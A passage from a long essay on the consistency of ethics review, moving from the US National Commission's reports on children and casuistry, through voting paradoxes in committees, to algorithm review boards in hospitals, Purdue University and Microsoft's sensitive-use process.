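The content of those statements fits his account less well. Both rest on the same three principles: beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm), respect for persons, and justice. Neither appeals to Catholic or humanist doctrine, and two commissioners, including the chairman, Kenneth Ryan, signed both. The statements differ over how the principles fit together. In the first, they are considerations to balance and rank when they conflict, while in the second, research must satisfy all three to be ethical. That is a real disagreement, but a much smaller one than Toulmin describes. Members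 wrote these statements for publication, however, and Toulmin may have heard more personal reasons in the meetings.

The dissents are harder to reconcile with his account. Robert Turtle, an attorney, accepted the principles of beneficence and justice and used both to argue against the majority. He argued that sick children already bear more risk than healthy ones, so justice forbids adding to their burden and beneficence calls for giving them more protection. Here the members shared their principles but disagreed about the case, the reverse of the pattern that made the Commission famous.

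Toulmin also says that when the commissioners were not quite unanimous, they always knew what they disagreed about. Ryan thought otherwise. He replied in print that Turtle had misunderstood the recommendation, which covered only research into the children's own disorders and so excluded healthy children. Ryan was probably right about what the recommendation said, but he did not answer the objection that a sick child already has enough to bear.

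Some of the unanimity came from bargaining. Turtle wrote that he had voiced many reservations and that the members had "reached accommodations" on all but one. He had feared a "kiddie draft" for risky research during some future health scare, for instance, but a requirement to notify Congress first had eased his mind. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, distinguishes an overlapping consensus, in which people reach the same conclusion from different premises, from a compromise, in which each side gives something up and still privately prefers its own view. Relying on Toulmin, Benjamin classes the Commission's agreement as an overlapping consensus, but the report on children suggests that it was partly a compromise.

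On fetal research, even bargaining failed to win over one member. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner David W. Louisell* rejects two recommendations, along with the reasoning and definitions behind them, on the ground that they sacrifice innocent human life to a supposed social need. Comparing cases does little to resolve a disagreement over whether the fetus is a person with a full claim to protection.

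### The case for reasoning from cases

Jonsen and Toulmin set out to rehabilitate casuistry, a method that starts from cases on which nearly everyone agrees. The reasoner asks which features settle the clear case, how far a new case shares them, and whether the differences matter. Taking a blood sample from a healthy child is acceptable because the risk is tiny and familiar. Taking an extra spinal sample from a child with leukaemia is familiar but riskier, so the remaining question is whether the added risk is small enough. People can often settle that question without agreeing on why it is wrong to put a child at risk.

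Toulmin thought that rules applied without this kind of discrimination could be cruel. He describes a disabled woman who ran a telephone answering service from her bed because her benefits didn't cover her rent and food. The local Social Security office cut her payments and demanded some of the money back, and she took her own life. The television reporter who covered the story concluded that there ought to be a rule against this. Toulmin was struck that the reporter had not suggested giving the office discretion to bend its existing rules.

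The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends this kind of agreement more generally in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He observes that people in legal disputes often agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it without taking up fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. He thinks this contributes to social stability and lets people with very different beliefs show one another respect, since nobody has to lose an argument about first principles to settle a case.

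Sunstein's version fits the report on children better than Toulmin's does, because the commissioners in the majority agreed on a modest reason as well as a verdict. Both of their statements say that parents may already permit activities with some risk and no clear benefit. A commissioner who valued the family and one who mostly wanted better medicine could both accept that reason.

### Prediction, checking and new cases

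Critics can reply that this kind of agreement ends when the case changes. Suppose two members approve the spinal sample, one because the risk is small and the other because the child is used to the procedure. The researchers then ask to take the same sample from the patients' healthy siblings, for comparison. The first member approves because the risk is still small, but the second objects because the siblings are not used to the procedure. Someone who knew only the earlier verdict could not have predicted this split, or shown that either member had contradicted that verdict.

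A compromise is even harder to extend. Benjamin describes the British committee under Mary Warnock that recommended allowing research on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Neither the members who thought an embryo had the moral status of an adult nor those who cared mainly about the medical benefits could derive the 14-day limit from their own views. If scientists later ask for 21 days, a new committee will find little in the original agreement to reason from.

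Benjamin also recounts Ruth Macklin's story of a hospital ethics committee that tried to write a policy on blood transfusions for Jehovah's Witnesses. The members could not agree about pregnant patients. Some thought a pregnant woman could refuse a lifesaving transfusion like any other adult Witness, while some doctors said that the fetus was a second patient. After two years and several reversals, the committee gave up on a policy, described the competing principles and left the decision to patients and clinicians. The members agreed that other adult Witnesses could refuse, but comparing pregnant patients with them could not settle whether the two cases were alike in the ways that mattered.

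Robert Cooke, the other dissenter on the Commission, made a similar complaint about its work on children. The majority had left each local board to decide what counted as a "minor" increase in risk, without traditional guidelines or examples, and he expected "considerable disparity" between boards. The boards' later disagreement over the risk of a single genetic study showed that he was right to worry. The eleven commissioners could develop a shared sense of "minor" by meeting every month, but the boards that had to apply the word had not taken part in those meetings.

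Toulmin's own history of Roman law supports the critics more than he acknowledges. In early Rome, the College of Pontiffs settled disputes without citing rules or giving reasons. This worked because the city was small, its people had similar ideas of fairness, and they trusted the pontiffs. As Rome grew, junior judges took on part of the caseload. Citizens did not trust them in the same way, and rules developed partly to keep their rulings consistent. Toulmin thinks modern societies now rely too much on rules. But an organisation whose many reviewers decide for people who will never meet them is much more like the later Rome.

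According to Beauchamp, its staff philosopher, the Commission struggled with principles from 1974 to 1978 because Congress had told it to identify the basic ones. Its final scheme tied respect for persons to informed consent, beneficence to the weighing of risks and benefits, and justice to the choice of subjects. *Public Moral Discourse*, a background paper from the National Academies, says the Commission's recommendations rested on these principles. That overstates their role, since the same principles led Turtle to the opposite answer. They were still more than an afterthought, because the commissioners were already using all three in the report on children, a year before *The Belmont Report* came out.

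Turtle's dissent also contains the best reply to the critics. Beneficence and justice are such broad principles that no one could have predicted the vote just from knowing that the commissioners accepted them. The comparisons were much easier to check. Turtle pointed out that the argument from skiing applies to healthy children as much as to sick ones, so it cannot justify exposing only the sick ones to extra risk. He could make this precise and damaging objection because the majority had written the comparison down.

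Outsiders can contest a decision based on cases if the committee records which features of the case decided it. These records are less helpful for predicting decisions, because boards can record their comparisons faithfully and still come to decide similar cases differently, as American boards do when each follows its own local precedents.

### When the votes do not add up

So far the members have agreed on a verdict for different reasons. A committee can also agree on reasons but reject the verdict that follows from them. Suppose three people are deciding whether to release an AI system, and all accept that they should release it only if its benefit is large and its risk is acceptable.

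| | Is the benefit large? | Is the risk acceptable? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the committee holds, by two votes to one each time, that the benefit is large, that the risk is acceptable, and that it should not release the system. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it in courts, where three judges might find by majority that a contract was valid and that the defendant's conduct breached it, but also that the defendant was not liable. List and Pettit give a more extreme example, in which three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority answers yes to each of three questions, yet all three workers oppose the purchase.

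The pattern need not be rare. If each of three members has a 70 per cent chance of saying yes to each question, independently, then a member says yes to both with probability 0.49, yes only to benefit with probability 0.21, and yes only to risk with probability 0.21. The dilemma needs one member of each kind, and there are six ways to assign the three roles:

6 × 0.49 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.13

That is about one decision in eight. Real members influence one another, so the true figure could be quite different.

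A better voting rule won't solve this problem. List and Pettit prove that no method of combining judgments can always give a group complete and consistent views while meeting three modest requirements: it must work for any set of consistent individual views, count every member equally, and treat every question in the same way. A committee that wants consistent views must give up one of these requirements or leave some questions unanswered.

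A committee that votes on the premises gives up the equal treatment of questions. It votes on benefit and on risk, and the verdict follows automatically. In the example, it releases the system and its published reasons support that decision, but two of the three members think the decision is wrong. The procedure also gives members a motive to misstate their views. B believes the benefit is large but wants to stop the release. By voting no on benefit, B reverses the majority on that question and gets the result B thinks is right, but puts a false reason on the record.

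Voting on the verdict removes that motive and respects the majority's view of what to do. In the example, it blocks the release. But then no particular reason for the refusal has majority support, and if the committee has already recorded votes on benefit and risk, it has contradicted itself. A committee can easily do this by accident when the questions come up at different meetings. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and must decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. Each promise could have majority support, and a majority could still reject the cuts needed to pay for them.

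Discussion sometimes helps. If an odd number of members can be ordered so that, on every question, all the yes votes are on one side and all the no votes on the other, the middle member is always in the majority, and the group's views are as consistent as that member's. A, B and C cannot be ordered this way, because B and C are cautious about different things. A committee could also let its chair settle any contradiction, but this would give the chair more say than the other members.

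The committee could instead require more than a simple majority. For three questions, List and Pettit's result requires more than two-thirds support before the group endorses anything. In a committee of three that means unanimity, so A, B and C would endorse nothing. They would need a default for what happens to the system in the meantime, and that default would in effect determine the outcome.

### Publishing one set of reasons

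The National Commission could avoid much of this difficulty because it was free to publish several rationales. It printed two majority statements, a separate note by Louisell, both dissents and Ryan's reply. Louisell hoped that the alternative rationales "will not produce confusion". Even if they did, readers could see who held which view.

A committee that must explain its decision in a single statement has worse options. Suppose A, B and C vote on the verdict and refuse the release. They could write that the risk was unacceptable, but only B believes that, or that the benefit was too small, but only C believes that. All three could accept a sentence saying that most members did not find both the benefit and the risk acceptable, but it would not tell the developers what to change. The release would pass by two to one if the developers either lowered the risk enough to satisfy B or raised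 the benefit enough to satisfy C. They would learn this only from a statement that reported how the members had divided.

Commissions can face strong pressure to publish something vaguer. Benjamin quotes the chairman of a later presidential commission on medical ethics, who, together with a colleague, argued that a body with no power except persuasion needs to be nearly unanimous. When that commission considered access to health care, its staff wanted to speak of a right to care, but most of its members did not. They settled on a "societal obligation". One critic said this deprived poorly served patients of the language to make demands. Another said the commission should have set out the rival theories of justice and let society choose among them.

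Accountability for reasonableness does not require a single rationale. Daniels and Sabin ask for public grounds, and a committee can provide them by publishing its votes on each question as well as on the verdict. Where the rules require one coherent set of reasons, voting on the premises is more honest, provided that the members accept the resulting verdict. They should choose the procedure before they see the case because, in the example, whoever chooses it afterwards also decides whether the system is deployed.

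Even then, the published reasons are only as accurate as the members' understanding of their own reasons. *Ethical concerns in suicide research* reports that members of Australian committees said personal feelings and experiences played a part in their decisions. They often shared these in meetings, and some used the national code to structure the discussion. One added that members knew a subject they found sensitive might not trouble everyone else. Discussing feelings this way is sensible, but a committee can do it only if a member mentions them.

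Trust in the researcher may be harder to make explicit. *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*, a study of British reviewers, reports that it could outweigh procedure. One reviewer looked for integrity, modesty and a willingness to admit mistakes in applicants' answers, and called the judgment "kind of subjective – but not". Stark found that American boards judged researchers partly by how tidy their documents were, which seems to be a similar judgment made on paper. Interviews like these cannot establish how often trust changes a verdict. But the British reviewer also said that small procedural details start to matter when the committee cannot trust the applicant. If so, a long list of corrections to a consent form may sometimes mean that the committee doubted the person who wrote it, and making every correction will not resolve those doubts.

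## Review boards for algorithms in hospitals, banks and public bodies

Much of the software that organisations use on patients, borrowers and students never goes to a research ethics committee, because using it doesn't count as research. Some organisations have set up separate boards to review algorithms, but these boards rarely publish their decisions. The first detailed account of these boards came from interviews with people who dealt with them at work.

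### Eight boards in 2023

*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) reports on interviews conducted from July to September 2023 with 17 people who worked with AI or data science. Eight of them described a review board, including everyone from the health sector and both people from finance companies.

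| Board | Who sits on it | What it reviews | How it decides | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Privacy officers, researchers, industry and nonprofit representatives | Depends on risk | No decision power | None given |
| Technology | At least one technical member and one who studies technology's social effects | Documentation | No decision power | Not yet settled |
| Health 1 | One-third from leadership | Everything | Majority vote | Approvals; issues caught before deployment |
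| Health 2 | Ethics, privacy, security, legal, operational and clinical experts | Documentation | Unanimous vote | Not yet settled |
| Health 3 | Regulatory expert, biostatistician, operational leader, others as needed | Everything | Co-chairs decide | Registered tools; reviews and their outcomes |
| Health 4 | Clinicians | Tools in development, on request | No decision power | None given |
| Finance 1 | Model risk officers, with advice from data scientists | Everything, in proportion to risk | Consensus | Overdue findings |
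| Finance 2 | Model risk officers, with advice from data scientists | Everything, in proportion to risk | Consensus | No public failures |

Three of the boards could only advise. The other five could stop an algorithm, and between them they used four different decision rules.

None of the boards measured consistency. A board could approve one supplier's tool in March and refuse an identical one in June, and its counts of reviews and approvals would not show the inconsistency. Counting the issues caught before deployment is more useful because it at least records something the review achieved. The absence of public failures is a weak measure because a board can avoid them by luck.

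Outsiders could see very little of this work because organisations generally kept their AI policies internal. The exception was government, where interviewees described efforts to publish voluntary protocols, although the one government board had no power to make decisions.

Nobody in the study thought that a research ethics committee could oversee algorithms alone. Data projects are often exempt from its review, and it isn't designed to monitor a system for years after approval. *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, a study of committees in Tanzania, found that even for AI research, the committees' guidelines did not address some of the ethical issues, so members had to rely on their own judgment.

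The eight descriptions are weak evidence about any particular board because each comes from one anonymous person, usually a technical contributor who may not have known what happened elsewhere in the organisation. However, they show that boards with similar jobs worked under very different rules.

### What the decision rule does

The rule can matter more than the members. Take a board of seven, each of whom independently has an 80 per cent chance of approving a proposal. Under majority rule, at least four must approve, and the chance of that is

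35 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2³ + 21 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2² + 7 × 0.8⁶ × 0.2 + 0.8⁷ = 0.967

If the vote must be unanimous, the chance is

0.8⁷ = 0.210

The same seven people would approve about 97 per cent of proposals under majority rule and 21 per cent if they had to be unanimous. Two such boards would reach the same verdict 94 per cent of the time if both used majority rule, and 67 per cent of the time if both required unanimity. If one board used each rule, they would agree on only 23 per cent of proposals, even though their members were equally favourable to AI. The 94 per cent is not evidence of good judgment, however, because kappa would be zero, meaning that the boards would agree no more often than expected by chance given their approval rates.

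If votes are independent, knowing how one member voted doesn't help you predict how another will vote. But members of a real board read the same application, so they tend to like the same proposals. At the extreme, all seven would like the same 80 per cent of proposals, and both rules would approve exactly those. Most boards probably fall between full independence and full agreement.

Discussion also makes members' votes converge, as it did in the American review boards that Stark observed. But the voting rule affects the discussion. Four supporters can outvote a worried privacy lawyer under majority rule, but under unanimity they have to persuade her, perhaps by agreeing to delete patients' messages after a week. A board that requires unanimity might therefore approve far more than 21 per cent of proposals while attaching more conditions, and those conditions would depend on who attended.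 Decisions by consensus, the rule at both finance companies, depend heavily on how long an objector is willing to hold out.

Hadley and colleagues found that some boards with 12 or more members delegated reviews to groups of three or four. If approval had to be unanimous and members voted independently, a full board of 12 would approve 7 per cent of proposals, while a group of three would approve 51 per cent.

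Schuett and colleagues point out that a board can require a majority of all its members or only of those present. Under the first rule, an absence is in effect a vote against. If five of the seven members attend, the chance of approval is 74 per cent when four votes are required and 94 per cent when three are enough.

### Hospital committees in 2025 and 2026

Hospitals now have many more formal processes for reviewing algorithms. *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026), in the trade publication Digital Health Insights, reports that intake committees and validation studies exist "almost everywhere" in American health systems, but that far fewer systems know who checks a tool 18 months after launch.

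Few figures are available yet on what the committees decide. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) reports that a 25-member committee at CommonSpirit Health, which runs 150 hospitals, has rejected 17 proposed uses. The system has 260 active AI tools. If the committee approved only those 260, it rejected 17 of 277 proposals, or 6 per cent. This estimate is rough because some tools may predate the committee and CommonSpirit has not given the total number of proposals.

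The reason for one of CommonSpirit's refusals is public. CommonSpirit dropped an AI scribe, which writes clinical notes from conversations, because the supplier could not meet its requirements on the use of patient data. The decision put privacy ahead of convenience for clinicians and showed that the committee could stop a purchase. But one reason out of 17 is not enough to show whether the committee would treat the next supplier the same way.

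Many committees have options short of refusing a proposal. Peairs (2025) reports in *AI and Governance* that Johns Hopkins Medicine has a 21-member oversight council above separate subcouncils for imaging, clinical care and operations. The subcouncils use a scoring rubric and seven principles, including fairness, privacy and evidence of effectiveness. They can advance a proposal, reject it or put it on hold for more information, and they often ask for a pilot followed by another evaluation.

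A request for a pilot can hide disagreement, as an English committee's provisional opinion can, but a pilot also produces new facts. Johns Hopkins piloted a tool for summarising hospital stays, found that it failed, and began testing a new version.

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a more gradual scheme at Duke's health system for approving reusable AI tasks that search and summarise patient records. A single clinician can use a new task without further approval but must check every output. A launch to about 6 to 20 users requires at least 30 evaluated runs. Release to all eligible users requires continuing checks, including automated tests of whether the system behaves consistently across cases. Two tasks had completed approval for the whole health system, and the rest remained at individual or small-group scale.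 Staying at that scale is a normal outcome of the scheme and should not be counted as a refusal. The consistency tests apply to the software's answers, not to the people who approve it.

AHA reports that Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee instead of creating a separate AI committee. The health system also set up teams to approve tools within their own areas, with a target of 30 days. Reviewers in each area should understand the work better than a general committee would, but they may apply different privacy standards unless somebody compares their decisions.

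Some boards have a second role that could affect their judgment. Mount Sinai, a New York health system, asks its AI Review Board to review requests and also to integrate AI into clinical care and promote awareness of it. Reviewers who promote a technology may know it well, but a patient contesting an approval could reasonably ask whether the board favored approval from the start.

Published frameworks do little to fill the gap in evidence. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* reviewed 19 frameworks and found that only six of the documents came from primary studies. A well-known Stanford framework assesses whether a model is fair, useful and reliable, but *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* criticises it for reaching a go or no-go decision without a standard test of the model's performance. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), which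 draws on a survey of more than two dozen health system leaders, found significant gaps in validation and in measuring success.

None of these hospital accounts includes a test in which two committees reviewed the same tool. *A Comprehensive, Valid, and Reliable Tool to Assess the Degree of Responsibility* describes a similar study of whether individual raters gave similar scores to 25 digital health products, some with AI and some without. Hospitals could borrow the design by sending 25 anonymised proposals to several committees, though they would also need to compare the committees' reasons. Committee members argue with one another, unlike individual raters filling in a scoring tool.

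### Triage before the committee

Committees can't discuss every tool, so somebody has to decide which ones they see. *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* describes how one health system does this. A reviewer from the data science team works through ten screening questions with the "business owner", the leader responsible for deploying the tool. If every answer is no, the tool is considered low risk and skips further review. Any yes leads to a longer set of questions, and tools rated high risk at that stage go to the AI governance committee. About half of the tools have been rated low risk.

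The imagined hospital chatbot that alerts a suicidal patient's next of kin would almost certainly reach the committee. One screening question is whether the AI might damage trust between patients and the health system. If the answer is yes, the tool is considered high risk unless later discussion changes that answer. The committee could allow the alerts under high-risk conditions, ask for a pilot or research study, or refuse them.

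The checklist looks more consistent than a discussion, but it has the same weakness as a unanimous vote, because a single answer can change the result. Consider a harmless tool that should get ten noes. If a reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly answering yes to each question, the tool passes with probability

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

Two reviewers making independent mistakes would send it down the same route only 52 per cent of the time. These mistakes are on the side of caution, and a later conversation can correct them, but small differences in how people read a question could have a large effect on what the committee sees. FAIR-AI's designers acknowledge that the questions may need changes before different reviewers assign the same risk, and leave that work to future evaluations.

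During triage, the business owner who wants the tool also helps classify it, by supplying the evidence and joining the discussion of possible harms. This makes sense for working out how the tool will fit into a ward's routine, but less sense for judging whether its risks are minor. The framework does leave a record, since every tool gets a summary statement and users of a high-risk tool get a label summarising the review.

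Purdue University, a public university in Indiana, explains its process openly. Its Data Ethics Committee must approve any AI use that draws on university data or makes decisions on behalf of people. Staff submit an online form, and the committee assigns the request to one of three tracks:

| Track | Which requests | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | Low-risk tools, such as writing assistants | Self-assessment checklist; answer within five business days |
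| Expedited | Tools very similar to an approved one, or urgent requests from leadership | Legal, data, security and accessibility experts; answer within two weeks |
| Comprehensive | Medium or high risk | Committee vote at a monthly meeting |

The expedited track is a simple system of precedent. An applicant has to name an earlier use that the new one resembles, which encourages reviewers to treat like cases alike. But only approvals serve as precedents. A department might cite an approved tool for drafting staff emails to get one for emails to students, then cite the second to get one for letters about financial aid. Each step could look small, although the committee might have objected to the last tool if it had come first. Urgency is also an odd reason to put a request on this track, since it doesn't make the new use any more like an earlier one.

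Purdue University's *Submitting ideas for AI use* lists the committee's questions with weak and strong sample answers. A strong answer about human oversight explains that staff must edit an AI-drafted email and tick a box before they can send it, and that supervisors audit a tenth of the emails each month. Writing only that a human is "in the loop" is not enough. Better answers should prevent disagreements that arise only because one reviewer guessed at a missing fact.

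Example answers will not settle how much privacy to give up for a working system. In one strong answer, a department keeps every prompt for 30 days to help fix faults, including any personal details a student types by accident. The answer is strong because it is specific, but an applicant still can't tell whether the committee would accept 90 days, or why 30 is better than seven. Publishing a few decided cases would help more.

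Refused applicants can appeal by adding documents or changing the proposal. This partly meets the revision condition in accountability for reasonableness, because new evidence can change the result. However, the published process does not include a separate body to hear appeals. It also includes no way for a student to object to an approval, only a way for the department that wants the tool to appeal a refusal.

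### Designing a board that can say no

Schuett and colleagues set out the choices a company faces when it creates an AI ethics board. They judge each option by how much it would reduce the risks of AI rather than by consistency, but several of the choices are relevant to consistency.

The most important design choice is whether the board belongs to the company. A contract can make an external board's decisions binding, although the worst legal consequence of ignoring them would be liability for breach. An internal board can get information more easily, but management can disband it and its decisions are very hard to make legally binding. The hospital committees are mostly internal, so their power lasts only as long as executives support them. Interviewees told Hadley and colleagues the same thing, and one said in effect that people care if their boss cares.

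A contract could still let the company's directors override the ethics board, for example by the same voting majority the board had used. The board could still be useful if the company had to publish its reasons for an override, because outsiders could then see which value the directors had put first, whereas quiet pressure on an internal committee leaves no public record.

Appointments affect a board's consistency over time. Schuett and colleagues favor letting members choose their own successors, because otherwise the company could gradually change the board's direction. They also say that nobody should be able to remove a member over the substance of a decision. Both rules protect independence, but a board that chooses its own successors could also preserve its early habits, including bad ones. The first appointments are especially important. Google closed its external AI council one week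 after announcing it, following protests over two of the members.

Companies can also influence a board less visibly, through money and information. A company that pays a board directly can threaten to stop, so funding through a trust is safer. It can also hide an awkward test result in a long document or supply it late. Two boards might then disagree about the same product because they had read different files, and no voting rule would fix that. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to check management's account against other sources, such as internal auditors and trusted employees.

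They also suggest that one external board could serve several companies and build up expertise. Like the single review board for American trials, it would give those companies one answer without showing that another board would agree. Their idea of a central organisation overseeing many ethics boards is more promising, because that organisation could send the same case to all of them, as the Health Research Authority does in England.

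### Getting round the board

A board can only decide the cases that reach it. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for three years. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the board's 11 members resigned. The board had published two annual reports and was more open than most, but this openness gave it no power over a proposal that Axon never submitted to it.

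Organisations have an incentive to skip review. Thirteen of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed mentioned tension between responsible AI and profit, and seven said others saw governance as losing money by slowing development. One interviewee described an approval process at a health organisation that could take more than a year.

The figures on how often people bypass review come from EY, a consultancy that sells advice on managing AI and so benefits when the problem looks large. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47 per cent of AI decision-makers told EY they knew their organisation had bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster. An earlier EY poll of technology executives, reported in *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), put the share of department-level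 AI projects without formal approval or oversight at 52 per cent. The first figure doesn't show how often each organisation bypassed governance, so one that did so on a single project in a hundred counts the same as one that did so on all hundred. Even so, the figures would have to be greatly exaggerated for bypassing to be rare.

Some AI is used without committee review even though nobody is trying to evade it. Digital Health Insights describes AI features that suppliers switch on inside software a hospital already uses, such as its finance and staffing system. A new product would have gone through intake, but nobody submits a form for an update. Two hospitals with identical committees and rules could therefore run different AI on their patients' data, depending on which supplier released an update.

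Purdue University asks people to report misuse of approved AI tools and any tools that were never approved, and it can start monitoring early in response. These reports depend on a colleague noticing the AI and knowing that it needed approval.

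## Sensitive uses of AI at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft, like Purdue, relies on its employees to notice which uses of AI need closer review. Employees must report "sensitive uses" to a central review programme that the company set up in 2017. Google and IBM formed ethics committees in 2018. All three companies have turned down business after such a review and have described a few of these refusals to reporters or in training material. That gives outsiders more to examine than most hospital boards do, although the companies chose which cases to describe.

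### From an employee's report to a decision

A Microsoft team that builds an AI system fills in an impact assessment. Under the 2022 version of the company's internal Responsible AI Standard, the team first checks whether the system is a "restricted use" and then whether it is a sensitive one. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) explains that restricted uses come with specific limits, which the company's Office of Responsible AI sets in advance and updates from time to time. Sensitive uses are those that could significantly affect people or society. For these, the team must notify the Office and take extra steps, which leaves more to judgment.

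Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts a use of AI as sensitive if it meets any of three criteria. It could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that decides which patients get health care first. It could cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alarm in a factory could. Or it could restrict human rights, for example through cameras in public places that deter people from assembling. Foreseeable misuse counts as well as intended use. The imagined hospital chatbot would qualify because an alert to a violent relative could lead to injury, and probably also because the alert would reveal something private.

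Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page for other organisations, describes what happens next. The employee submits the case through a central tool, which routes it to a Responsible AI Champ, a colleague who advises on the company's AI policies alongside another job. The Champ gathers the facts with the project team and the Office of Responsible AI, works through a guided assessment of the likely effects on people, and looks for earlier guidance on a similar case. If there is none, or if the case needs more expertise, the Champ takes it to a panel of experts.

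The search for earlier guidance resembles the searchable precedent that American review boards have tried to build, except that outsiders can't see Microsoft's cases. It should make Microsoft's decisions more consistent with one another, but a lot depends on which cases the champion counts as similar. One champion might treat face recognition at a stadium gate as a repeat of an approved system for office doors, while another might think the crowds raise a new question and send the case to the panel.

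The training page describes the panel as it worked under Aether, an advisory committee of researchers, engineers and policy experts that Microsoft launched in 2017. In 2019 the company created the Office of Responsible AI and moved the review programme there, though for a time the Office gathered the facts and an Aether working group weighed them. Microsoft's 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes the later arrangement, in which a permanent team reviews the cases and takes only those with particularly high impact to a Sensitive Uses Panel.

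| Step | Older path | Present path |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Responsible AI Champ and the Office of Responsible AI | Sensitive Uses team in the Office of Responsible AI |
| Expert panel | Sensitive Uses Working Group of Aether | Sensitive Uses Panel, with experts in human rights, social science, privacy and security |
| Further advice | The full Aether committee | Not described |
| Final decision on the hardest cases | Senior Leadership Team | Senior Leadership Team, according to the training material |

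The top executives, who are also responsible for the company's profits, therefore have the last word on whatever Microsoft considers most sensitive, novel and significant. The 2026 report describes a Responsible AI Council led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The council holds quarterly oversight meetings, but the report does not say whether it decides individual cases. To decide all of the more than 450 sensitive uses a year, it would have to handle over 110 at each meeting, so nearly every case must be decided at a lower level.

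### Three requests for face recognition

The training page describes a law enforcement agency's request to use face recognition for three purposes: checking drivers' identities during traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and confirming who prisoners were as they moved around inside. The champion and the Office sent all three to Aether's working group, which considered each one separately.

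The group declined to support using the system in traffic stops because it thought the technology and the arrangements around it were not mature enough to limit the harm from mistakes. Microsoft explained this to the agency, which dropped the idea. The group agreed to a proof of concept for the two prison uses, with conditions. People had to keep appropriate control over the system, Microsoft and the customer had to exchange feedback, and the customer had to train its staff and come back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else.

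A calculation with invented numbers shows why the setting matters. Suppose police scan 10,000 drivers, ten of whom are on a list of suspects. The system recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,990, or about 100 people. About 92 per cent of the 109 people flagged are then not on the list, and each of them is at the roadside with an armed officer. According to Microsoft's page, studies have found higher error rates for women and minorities. If that is true of this system, they will make up more than their share of the people wrongly flagged.

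In a prison, staff already have a photograph of everyone, control the lighting and the camera, and can check a doubtful match before the prisoner goes anywhere. Errors should therefore be rarer and easier to correct. The decisions differed because of how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could correct it.

Consent does not explain the different decisions, since a prisoner is probably even less able than a driver to refuse a face scan. A panel that gave more weight to free consent, as review boards often do when research involves prisoners, could have rejected all three uses or required another way for prisoners to identify themselves. Microsoft's page does not mention this issue, so readers can't tell whether the group considered it.

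The reasons also leave unclear what the group refused. The agency asked to check drivers' identities, which could mean comparing a driver's face with their licence photograph. The group turned down a system for spotting "persons of interest", which means searching a list of many people and produces far more false matches. An agency that wanted only the licence check would not know whether this precedent applied to it.

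Smith told a Stanford conference about two decisions very similar to those on the training page, and they may well be the same cases (Claims Journal, 2019). Microsoft turned down a California agency that wanted to run a face scan every time its officers pulled someone over, because innocent women and members of minorities would be held for questioning more often. It agreed to supply an American prison, where it expected the system to be limited in scope and to improve safety. Smith also described a case that the training page leaves out, in which Microsoft declined to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rated as not free, because it would have suppressed freedom of assembly. Better accuracy might eventually have answered the objection to the traffic stops, but it would have made the cameras a greater threat to freedom of assembly.

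In June 2020 Smith said that Microsoft would not sell face recognition to American police departments until a national law grounded in human rights governed it, a broader rule reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (Vanian, 2020). Microsoft then no longer had to weigh requests like the one about traffic stops. But because prisons are not police departments, the other two requests were still open to argument.

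### What the 2026 report discloses

From July 2025 to June 2026 the programme carried out more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews, or about nine a week. Separately, product teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release, about 48 a week. Both figures have grown quickly, from about 300 sensitive uses received in 2023 and about 1,300 generative AI cases reported for 2024. To cope with the volume, Microsoft now has employees answer a few factual questions, and software routes them to the requirements that match their answers.

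More than 30 per cent of the recent sensitive uses involved agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Nearly 30 per cent, or about 135 cases, were custom systems for particular customers. Of those, 21 per cent were in health care and life sciences and 10 per cent in financial services, so the panel or the team handled perhaps 28 custom health cases and 13 or 14 financial ones. An auditor could read all of them in a week or two to check whether Microsoft treats similar customers alike.

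The public can read a handful of case studies, which include some conditions and reasons. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. It also refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance. Some managers would presumably want such evaluations, so the refusal gives up some usefulness to protect workers. Copilot Health, which answers questions using people's medical records, went first to a limited group of American adults after more than 250 clinicians helped test it.

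The clearest tradeoff comes from an image generator rather than a Sensitive Use case. Testers found that it sometimes drew children unprompted, as in a picture of people on a trampoline. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures, because of the risk to children. Outsiders can challenge this decision because Microsoft stated both the benefit and the drawback, though this would be easier if it had also said how many harmless pictures the filter blocked.

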